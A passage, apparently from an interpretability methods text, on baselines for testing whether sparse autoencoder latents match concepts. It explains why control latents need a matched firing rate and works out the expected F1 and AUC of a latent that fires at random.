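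A concept can accurately describe a latent even if the match doesn't beat this baseline. If a random latent fired on 95% of a concept's cases and on almost nothing else in held-out text, the concept would describe it well. The baseline tests the further claim that the match results from training the autoencoder. To test whether the language model learned the concept, the comparison should instead use an autoencoder trained on a randomised model.

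Comparison latents should also fire about as often as the latent under test. A latent that fires at random on a share $f$ of inputs, when a share $\pi$ are positive, has a precision of about $\pi$ and a recall of about $f$, so its F1 is about

$$\frac{2\pi f}{\pi+f} .$$

With 10% positives, a latent unrelated to the concept has an expected F1 of 0.02 if it fires on 1% of inputs and 0.17 if it fires on half of them. Its AUC averages 0.5 in both cases, but with 50 examples of each class the standard deviation is about 0.01 for the rare latent and at least 0.05 for the frequent one. A frequently active latent can therefore beat rarely active controls on either measure without being related to the concept. The same problem affects tests that remove a latent, so the neutrino study matched its controls by firing rate.
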